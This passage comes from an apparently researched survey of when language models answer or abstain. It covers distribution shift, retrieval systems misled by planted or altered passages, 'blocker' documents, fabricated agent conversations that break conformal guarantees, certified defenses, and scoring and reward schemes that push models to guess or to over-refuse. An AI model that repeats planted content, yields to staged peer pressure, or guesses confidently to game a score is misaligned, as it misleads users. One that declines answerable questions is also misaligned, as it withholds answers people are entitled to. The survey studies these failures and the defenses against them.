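Detecting harm from a shift requires knowing some of the right answers, so a developer could have people check a random sample of the system's answers. A sample of 50 will contain six or more errors about 4% of the time if selective risk is still 5%, and about 78% of the time if it has risen to 15%. Repeating the test every week requires a threshold higher than six errors to keep false alarms rare. The test also finds errors only after people check the answers, which may be too late for the users who received them.

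An alarm is useful only if the system responds well to it. Saeed and colleagues responded to alarms by switching to a stricter threshold. On MMLU questions, the share of streams with selective risk above 10% after the shift fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer requests that often fitted none of the listed options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the small model. The stricter threshold cut coverage from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers more reliable.

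### Retraining on the new domain

A developer who has labelled examples can correct the model itself. Saeed and colleagues trained on 300 examples from each new domain and held out 260 for checking. They kept an update only if it significantly improved accuracy on 80 of the held-out examples and lowered performance on older tasks by no more than 5 points. An earlier version retrained only when the model had become worse, so it skipped the customer requests, where the model had not become worse but training could still add 18–26 points.

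The small model averaged 70.5% accuracy across old and new tasks, compared with 66.3–68.1% under five other training methods. Most of the advantage came from training on old examples and limiting how far the model could change. Removing the check on updates lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. For the larger model, the check rejected small but real improvements on financial news because 80 examples were too few to confirm them. That model scored 0.4–1.4 points below the alternatives.

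Retraining also requires a new threshold. The small model had previously abstained on all the customer requests, but after recertification on 160 examples it could answer 44.5% of them with a selective risk of 4.5%. On financial news, it answered only five of 400 questions and got two wrong. Five answers are too few to estimate the true risk reliably, but the result shows that a nominal certificate based on a small sample may provide little assurance.

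### What chosen shifts can show about unforeseen ones

A single benchmark can refute the claim that a threshold works under any shift, as Li's 12 combinations clearly do. Benchmarks can also show which kinds of change a method can't detect, as the news feed did. Estimating how often a method will fail in future is much harder, because nobody can draw a random sample of future shifts.

If a rule met its target in all nine of Saeed and colleagues' environments, and those nine were a random sample of the shifts it would face in use, the 95% upper bound on the share of future shifts where it misses the target would still be 28%. Running each environment three times doesn't provide 27 independent shifts, since the runs share the same test questions.

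The environments were not a random sample. Saeed and colleagues also redesigned their system after earlier versions failed on the same benchmark, so the environments became less unexpected as the work went on. They derived the stricter threshold in the last row of the table from an analysis after the main tests, and they say it needs confirmation on other shifts.

Evidence on training for unforeseen shifts is mixed. Kamath and colleagues found that training on one unfamiliar domain helped with another. Saeed and colleagues added proxy tasks to the data used to certify the learned score's threshold. The number of tests above the 10% target fell from six to three for the larger model but rose from four to five for the small one.

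The benchmarks also don't test cases where the right answer changes. When Japan gets a new prime minister, similarity weights, drift detectors and label counts register no change. In their closest test to this, Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so the question stayed the same but every choice was wrong. Their drift measure flagged none of these cases. The full system abstained on about 40% of them on average, but the larger model's rate ranged from 14% to 72% across three training runs.

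## Experiments with untrusted context

In most of the experiments so far, nobody chose the inputs to make the system fail. An attacker who writes part of a model's context can make the model answer when it should abstain, for example by planting a page that names an author for *Starlight Reverie*. The attacker can also make the model abstain when it could have answered, for example by planting a page that contradicts a true one.

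Both failures also happen without an attacker. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked a retrieval system which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium. The documents didn't contain the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, so the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange". In another case, the software cut off the sentence with the answer when it split a document into passages, and the system replied that the documents didn't specify it.

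### Missing and misleading passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built a benchmark called GRAB-RAG, which asks the same question with four different sets of five passages:

| Condition | Passages | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five that support the right answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three that support it and two related ones that don't | Answer |
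| Missing | Five related ones without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One that supports a wrong answer and four related ones without the answer | Abstain |

The misleading condition represents an attacker who controls the text of one passage in five. In one example, the misleading passage credits Anne Archer with a song that Tami Lynn sang.

Setiawan tested three open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Only 532 of the 1,000 questions had a usable misleading version. Setiawan prompted the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. On average, the models answered 0.3% of the questions when the evidence was missing and 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers given with misleading passages, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right.

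The models answered 43–74% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions, but only 14–28% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that the difference arises because HotpotQA questions combine several facts, so changing one often breaks the chain of reasoning and makes the passage look inconsistent.

The models were small. The misleading set never included a passage with the right answer, so these results don't show how models behave when a false source and a true one disagree.

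### The cost of each check

An instruction to abstain when information is lacking doesn't tell a model to check whether the information is true. Setiawan compared this instruction with four other approaches. The last column covers the questions that a model answered correctly under the plain instruction when given supportive passages, and shows how many of them it declined under each of the other approaches.

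| Approach | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | – |
| Instruction to reason first about whether the evidence is sufficient | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check of the passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

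The plain instruction lowered coverage on supportive passages by 12.4 points, and only 54% of the answers it removed were wrong. Without the instruction, about 43% of all answers on supportive passages were wrong by an exact-match test, so the models were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of those questions to decline. Having the models reason first made little difference on misleading passages and removed more correct answers.

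For the comparison with memory, the model answers the question again without any passages. If it abstains or reports less than 50% confidence, the system ignores this second response. Otherwise, the system abstains when the two answers differ. This removed about 68% of the answers given with misleading passages, but also 58% of those given with supportive ones. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from answering fewer questions overall.

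The last approach uses a separate classifier to judge whether any passage contradicts the model's answer from memory. It was more selective, removing about 66% of answers to misleading passages and 31% of answers to supportive ones. But it can't help if the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

Both checks depend on the model's memory, and these models could answer only 12% of the misleading-test questions correctly without passages. Larger models can recall more facts, so the checks might hurt their performance less. But knowledge alone may not protect a model that reads the passages without these checks. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions with corrupted retrieval and found that accuracy without retrieval didn't reliably predict how well a model performed with corrupted passages. Moderate contradictions could also do more damage than obvious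 ones, so a check that catches only blatant falsehoods may miss some of the most harmful text.

### What counts as enough evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) defines the property that the abstention instruction tests for. A context is sufficient if it has enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. The answer needn't be correct, because a system in use doesn't have the correct answer to compare it with. If the only information in the context is that Ali lives in Paris, it isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

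By this definition, a page that gives a made-up author for *Starlight Reverie* is sufficient context. Contradictory context is insufficient unless something in it resolves the conflict. A system that follows the definition perfectly can therefore answer wrongly when it is given only a false page, or abstain unnecessarily when it is given a false page alongside a true one.

Retrieval can also make models answer more often when nobody has tampered with the retrieved passages. In tests on models from 2024, it reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this reduction is desirable, since the passages often contain the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

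Declining every question with insufficient context would be too strict. The leading models still got 35–62% of those questions right, because they knew the answer, filled a gap in the passages or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple selector on two signals, the model's confidence and a label for whether the context was sufficient. At most levels of coverage, it was 2–10% more accurate than a selector that used confidence alone. For one model on a hard dataset, the label added nothing. They didn't test hostile passages, and a convincing false page could raise both signals.

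Many newer systems decide for themselves when to search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they asked about unknown facts, contained false premises or left out necessary details. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the reported rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3. The average drop across the other eight was only about 2.5 points.

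The content of the retrieved documents mattered much more. Six models abstained on 16–20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when it all indicated that the question had no answer. Part of this gap may come from differences between the questions, since Xie and colleagues grouped them by what the search happened to find.

Documents of the second kind made up only 13–22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Few people would publish a page saying that an invented book like *Starlight Reverie* doesn't exist, so a false page about such a book may go uncontradicted.

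Xie and colleagues also raised correct abstention from 50% to 60–63% by telling models that they may abstain, showing them examples and having them first judge whether a question was answerable. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points. Adding ten documents per question that indicated it had no answer raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked them too low. The prompts have much smaller drawbacks than Setiawan's memory checks, but they address unanswerable questions rather than passages containing false answers.

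### Altered passages

An attacker may also be able to rewrite passages after the search has chosen them, for example by breaking into the server that stores them. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which received three passages per question and an instruction to answer only from them. The attacker could change the text of the passages, but not the model or which passages were chosen.

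| Altered passages | Right answers lost (95% interval) | Replies with planted content | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% (0–1.3%) | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% (25.0–47.6%) | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% (40.1–66.5%) | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% (51.5–92.0%) | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers only questions that the model got right with the original passages. The intervals are wide because the study's 1,911 replies came from only 37 distinct questions. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because the editing software found nothing to change in some passages. Some of the increase may therefore reflect which passages were easiest to alter.

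This version of the study replaces an earlier one, whose baseline was meant to be clean but contained one altered passage. Fasolino also withdrew the earlier ranking of kinds of alteration, because the software had altered fewer passages with some kinds than with others.

With three altered passages, the model abstained in 63% of cases and repeated planted content in only 15%, so tampering often led to over-abstention instead of a false answer. But readers would still have seen the false claim in some abstentions, because 57.6% of the replies that repeated planted content also said that the information was insufficient.

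When Fasolino supplied three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% with the original retrieved passages.

Whether this total abstention is a failure depends on what the system is for. A company that wants answers only from its own manuals would consider it correct. But the instruction also lets anyone who can replace the passages stop the system from answering, even when the model could answer from memory. A rise in abstentions is also not a reliable sign of an attack, because a bad search has the same effect.

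Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, found that an attacker can stop a system from answering a chosen question by adding a single "blocker" document to its database, without replacing anything. Experiments from 2025 showed that hostile changes to a prompt can also alter the confidence a model states, so a threshold on that confidence is unreliable under attack.

### Pressure from other models

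Messages from other AI agents are untrusted context too. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how such messages affect a guarantee that a developer has already calibrated. They calibrated split conformal prediction on models answering alone, with a 90% target for set coverage. The models then saw each question again with an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The attacker controlled these messages but had no access to the model's weights, its probabilities or the calibration data.

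Across four open-weight models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, average set coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It rose to about 94% when the other participants disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer.

The size of the loss follows from counting the questions that cross the cut-off. Let s₀ be the right answer's score when the model answers alone, s₁ its score under pressure, and q the cut-off. The set contains the right answer if its score is at most q. Questions whose sets contain the right answer both times cancel out, which leaves

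P(s₀ ≤ q) − P(s₁ ≤ q) = P(s₀ ≤ q < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ q < s₀)

The loss in set coverage equals the share of questions whose sets lose the right answer minus the share whose sets gain it. In one run, these shares were 19.8% and 3.2%, for a net loss of 16.6 points. Out of 1,000 questions, about 901 sets contained the right answer at first, 198 lost it and 32 gained it, which left 735.

Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system by averaging their probabilities. Its set coverage fell from 90% to 76% overall, but from 87% to 47% on one tenth of the questions. On these questions, the right answer had only just made it into the set, so a small drop in its probability was enough to remove it.

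An attacker can reduce set coverage without knowing the correct answers by targeting questions with low reported confidence. When hostile messages appeared only on the tenth of questions with the lowest reported confidence, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that a developer monitoring the average might dismiss.

### Why reweighting doesn't repair the loss

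Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, because the questions stay the same while the model's scores for their answers change. Because no question has become more or less common, reweighting gives each one a weight of 1 and does not change the cut-off.

A developer could instead treat the other agents' messages as part of the input. The change would then count as a covariate shift, which reweighting can sometimes correct. But the calibration examples contain no such messages, so there are no similar examples to reweight. The developer could add examples with hostile messages, but the attacker could then write different ones.

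Giving each model its own cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. With separate cut-offs, set coverage under pressure stayed at 90% for Gemma 2 9B but fell to 74% for Mistral 7B, 72% for Llama 3.1 8B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. Confidence wouldn't have revealed the difference between Gemma and Qwen, which were about equally confident when answering alone. The share of answers that a model changes under pressure was a better guide, at 16% for Gemma and 76% for Qwen. Developers can measure this share before deployment.

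Calibrating the combined system on answers given under pressure restored set coverage to 90% overall and to 84% on the vulnerable tenth, but only by enlarging the sets from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. Sets that large give a user little idea of which answer is right.

### Acting or escalating

Earlier work on debates between models proposed that the system act on the answer when such a set contains exactly one, and otherwise escalate the question to a person. As in attacks on learned deferral, an attacker who changes whether the system acts or escalates can do harm without altering the models.

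Hu and Su's combined system acted on 44.6% of the questions without pressure but only 9.2% under pressure, so the most common effect of pressure was extra work for people. The cases in which pressure changed the system's top answer from right to wrong were more dangerous. In 12.1% of these cases, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system acted on it without human review.

Some single models did much worse. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study. This model was also the most confident when it answered alone, so a developer who chose by confidence would have picked one that performed poorly.

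Two changes reduced the number of wrong actions, but both made the system less useful:

- **A stricter target.** Raising the set-coverage target from 90% to 95% cut the rate of wrong actions in these cases from 12.1% to 1.9%. Under pressure, the system then acted on only 2.6% of all questions, and set coverage on the vulnerable tenth was still 21 points below the target.
- **Calibration under pressure.** This cut the rate to 2.6%, but the system acted on only 3.6% of questions.

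A hospital might accept this, since a needless call to a doctor does less harm than a wrong action, but a company that installed the system to save staff time would get almost no benefit. The experiments used invented conversations and multiple-choice questions, so the rates could be very different for agents that use tools to check one another's work.

### Defenses with certificates

Some defenses come with a guarantee that holds whether or not the attacker's text resembles past data, as long as the attacker controls only a limited number of passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. Each hostile passage can therefore directly affect only one of the separate answers.

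For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote, with one vote per passage. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker controls one. If the right answer leads by at least two votes among the other nine, the attacker's vote can't make another answer win, whatever the tenth passage contains. For free text, the system counts keywords across the separate answers, and the model writes its final answer from the common keywords.

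Xiang and colleagues tested small models on 100 questions from each question set and 50 biographies. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, using voting for multiple choice and keywords for the rest. The last column gives the performance guaranteed against any attacker who inserts one passage, even an attacker who knows everything about the system.

| Task | No defense, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
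|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defense barely reduced accuracy on questions but made the biographies noticeably worse. In speed tests on a similar model, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question. The guarantee for short answers covers only about half of the questions the system normally gets right. Under the two attacks the researchers tried, accuracy on short answers stayed at 55–64%, but a better attack might lower it further. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the guarantee fell to zero.

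The guaranteed figures describe test questions for which the researchers knew the right answer and had the honest passages. A user can't tell from them whether a particular reply is safe. The figures also include only right answers, so they don't show whether the remaining questions would end in abstentions or errors.

RobustRAG's way of combining answers is weak on questions that call for abstention because it ignores every passage for which the model answers "I don't know". Suppose nine benign passages don't mention *Starlight Reverie* and a malicious one names an invented author. Only the answer from the malicious passage is counted, and with the paper's settings for short answers, a keyword then needs to appear only once, so the invented name would reach the final answer. The misleading condition in GRAB-RAG has the same structure, with one false passage among four that don't contain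 an answer.

This is consistent with the theorem. Xiang and colleagues point out that a good answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber hostile ones, and they don't try to guarantee anything for other questions. A developer could require at least two passages to agree before the system answers. That would block a single planted page, but the system would also have to decline every question that only one document can answer.

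More recent defenses make similar assumptions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a filter that removes documents whose internal representations in a separate language model differ from the others. The filter kept attack success rates low even against attackers who knew how the whole system worked. Its guarantee holds only if most of the retrieved documents are benign, and it assumes the attacker can't query the separate model. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines information from several small subsets of the retrieved texts, and in its default test one text in eight was malicious.

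An honest majority is plausible for a question about *Pride and Prejudice*, since thousands of people have written about it and an attacker would have to outrank most of them. It is much less plausible for a question about a small company or a private individual. If only three pages mention someone, an attacker can gain a majority by publishing four more.

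## Evidence on the pressure to answer

Even without an attacker, models answer when they should abstain. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that learns to imitate text will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none, and most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### Why imitation produces errors

The argument about imitation compares writing with a quiz. Half of the quiz items are statements drawn from error-free text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take the quiz by labelling an item "valid" whenever it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

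error rate of what the model writes ≥ 2 · error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between real text and the model's own text in the share that scores above the threshold.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each false statement above it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Below the threshold, the quiz mistakes are valid statements that the model failed to recognize as valid. A calibrated model's own text falls below the threshold as often as real text does. Valid statements in the model's below-threshold text have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of that text must be false.

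Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in real text belong to people the model has never read about. The model can't recognize those statements, which make up 10% of the quiz. At least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will therefore be false. The correction for |V|/|E| is small because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones.

This result matches Kalai and Vempala's earlier one on facts that appear once in the training data, and extends it to models that answer questions and to training text that contains "I don't know". Adding honest abstentions to the training text would therefore not remove the problem. For arbitrary facts, the lower bound on the error rate also subtracts a term for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If a fifth of the facts appear once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100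 million.

Models can also answer incorrectly when they aren't missing any facts. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the answer is in the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts letters reliably.

A model can avoid this bound by abstaining, as it can with Kalai and Vempala's. Developers train models further before release, and the second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is about the goal of that training.

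### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so a fabricated answer can outscore an abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in four other widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

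If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points and an abstention is worth nothing. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues showed how this affects rankings by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
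| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. For GPT-5-mini, that instruction turned about 62 abstentions per 100 questions into 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones, so its abstentions had withheld few right answers from users.

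### A score that states its penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when q is above t, so a model maximizes its score by answering only above the stated target. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model is 60% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

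The proposal by Kalai and colleagues uses the same arithmetic as Chow's rule. It is new in stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric, and in doing so in mainstream benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. The same model can then guess when there is no penalty and be careful when the penalty is high.

They tried this on SimpleQA with a safeguard against hallucination in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The first two results columns come from plain questions. The last column gives the average score when the prompt stated the equivalent of a 1-point penalty. Each cell shows the result without and then with the safeguard.

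| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard prevented many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score. It also raised scores when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but in that case the researchers used it to choose the better of two answers, not to abstain. That result therefore doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score on an accuracy test.

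### Whether models respond to stated penalties

Stating a penalty for wrong answers helps only if models act on it. In the SimpleQA test, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Without the safeguard, stating a 1-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

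Other tests found that models showed almost no response to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that wrong answers to mathematics, medical and science questions would carry penalties from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question.

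Low confidence doesn't reliably lead a model to abstain either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that applying a threshold to that same confidence afterwards raised the models' scores, which suggests that the stated confidence was useful but had little effect on whether they answered.

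Wording may explain some of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues' main prompts offered partial credit for abstaining instead of a mathematically equivalent penalty for errors. In *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how prompts can encourage abstention, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. However, Kalai and colleagues got similar results with penalties in a small check, so the difference may also come from the questions. A model may more easily notice that it doesn't know an obscure date than that it has miscalculated.

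An instruction can also change how often a model abstains without making it follow the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites experiments in which a plain "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B answer very few questions, and in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. A benchmark with an open rubric should therefore vary the penalty, because results at a single setting can't show whether a model responds to the penalty or only to the instruction to abstain.

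### Objections to the incentive account

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing accepts the mathematics but argues that the remedy would spoil the product, because users want confident answers to any question and checking confidence takes more computation than guessing. The objection about computation applies to Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, which calls the model three times instead of once. It applies less to training a model to abstain, which needs no extra calls when the model is in use.

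The objection about users depends on how often a model would abstain. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions in SimpleQA, but those questions are deliberately obscure, and a model would abstain less often on everyday ones. An open rubric also doesn't require a high threshold, since a user who wants a guess can ask the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so good results with open rubrics may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

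*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a different objection, that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two experimentally. It proposes comparing requests for citations that don't exist with requests for real but obscure ones. A model may be about equally unable to retrieve either, but the honest reply differs.

The survey of benchmarks also can't show how much hallucination the scoring causes, because developers don't train on leaderboard scores alone. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, since OpenAI released it even though it often abstained and lost accuracy by doing so. Experiments that change only the reward give better evidence.

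### Preference training and calibration

In much of a chatbot's later training, human raters compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that score highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias. It adds that language models used as judges favor long replies and often accept fluent falsehoods. If a reward model scores "I'm not sure" below a confident guess, training will discourage abstaining even when abstaining is the right response.

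Preference training can also make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters can recognize as false. A rater will find it much harder to notice an invented birthday for an obscure person they have never heard of.

Later training can also make the probabilities that a selector uses less accurate. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. Such a model could follow a 75% rule exactly and still answer questions it should have declined, because answers it rates at 75% may not be right three times in four. The plots don't show which part of the training was responsible, or whether the model also got worse at ranking its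 answers by how likely they are to be right, which selection depends on.

### Rewards that suppress or restore abstention

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, so it creates the same incentive to answer as an accuracy test. *KARL* (2026) tested this reward on Natural Questions. Accuracy improved, including on other datasets, but the models stopped abstaining altogether and often hallucinated. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models also abstained less than the models they were built from, although later results on Qwen3-14B were mixed.

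A penalty for wrong answers restores abstention, but the outcome can depend on how quickly the model improves. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, where it was initially right about 70% of the time when it answered. With a penalty of about 3, answering gains points on average only if accuracy is above 75%. The model passed that level within 40 training steps and went on answering 94% of the problems. With a penalty of about 9, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77–80%, and it stopped answering within 80 steps. Che and colleagues' condition for collapse, that answering everything would lose points on average, held at the start of both runs, but the model avoided collapse in the first because it learned fast enough.

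Training one model to follow whatever penalty a user states has been harder. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt. Across the range of penalties, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which hides the size of the penalty. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, removed this division and got a much stronger response. If half of the sampled answers to a question are right and half are wrong, subtracting only the average reward gives ±1 with a penalty of 1 but ±5 with a penalty of 9, so the model can learn that errors matter more at high targets.

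At high targets, large penalties for wrong answers tend to dominate and destabilize training, so He and colleagues gradually scale down all the rewards at those targets as training proceeds. By the end, at a 90% target, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio of penalty to reward, which determines when answering is worthwhile, stays at 9.

Across eight benchmarks, raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with two earlier methods, including TruthRL, barely responded to the target. The new model is more controllable, but its accuracy fell about 9 points short of the 90% target, so users can't treat the target as a guarantee.

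### Asking again after an abstention

A user who gets "I don't know" can ask again, and the next reply may be an answer because models sample their words at random. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles with a small model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. When they repeated each question until the model answered, up to 64 times, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Roughly four in five of the extra answers were right. Under that penalty, answering scores better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, so many of the original abstentions had been unnecessary.

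Asking repeatedly is riskier when the model can't know the answer. Suppose a model correctly abstains 95% of the time when asked who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, and invents an author the other 5%. Someone who asks 64 times and gets independent replies has a 96% chance of getting an invented author at least once. Measuring abstention only on first replies would not reveal this risk.

A user may also argue for a particular wrong answer. Hu and Su's experiments with invented conversations suggest that models vary greatly in how readily they give in to such pressure. But the pressure in those conversations appeared to come from other participants, and a model may respond differently to an insistent user.

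### The cost of abstaining too often

Rewards can also make a model abstain too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model did best on unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. Adding that penalty recovered much of the lost accuracy.

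A model can decline some answerable questions while still answering many unanswerable ones. In the same study, Qwen2.5-32B declined 11.5% of the answerable questions and only 56.9% of the unanswerable ones before any such training. Adding examples to the prompt raised these rates to 15.0% and 66.2%. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, an instruction to abstain eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o but made it decline 10% of the answerable items.

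Whether the lost answers are a fair price depends on what an error costs. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with different penalties. Their figures imply roughly these results:

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lost one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error it prevented. That is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a student checking homework would probably prefer the penalty of 1.

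### What developers ask of their models

The developers' published guidelines treat both wrong answers and needless abstentions as mistakes, but don't set a confidence threshold for answering. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The December 2025 version ranks abstaining below a right answer and above a wrong one, but this ranking doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it is 60% confident.

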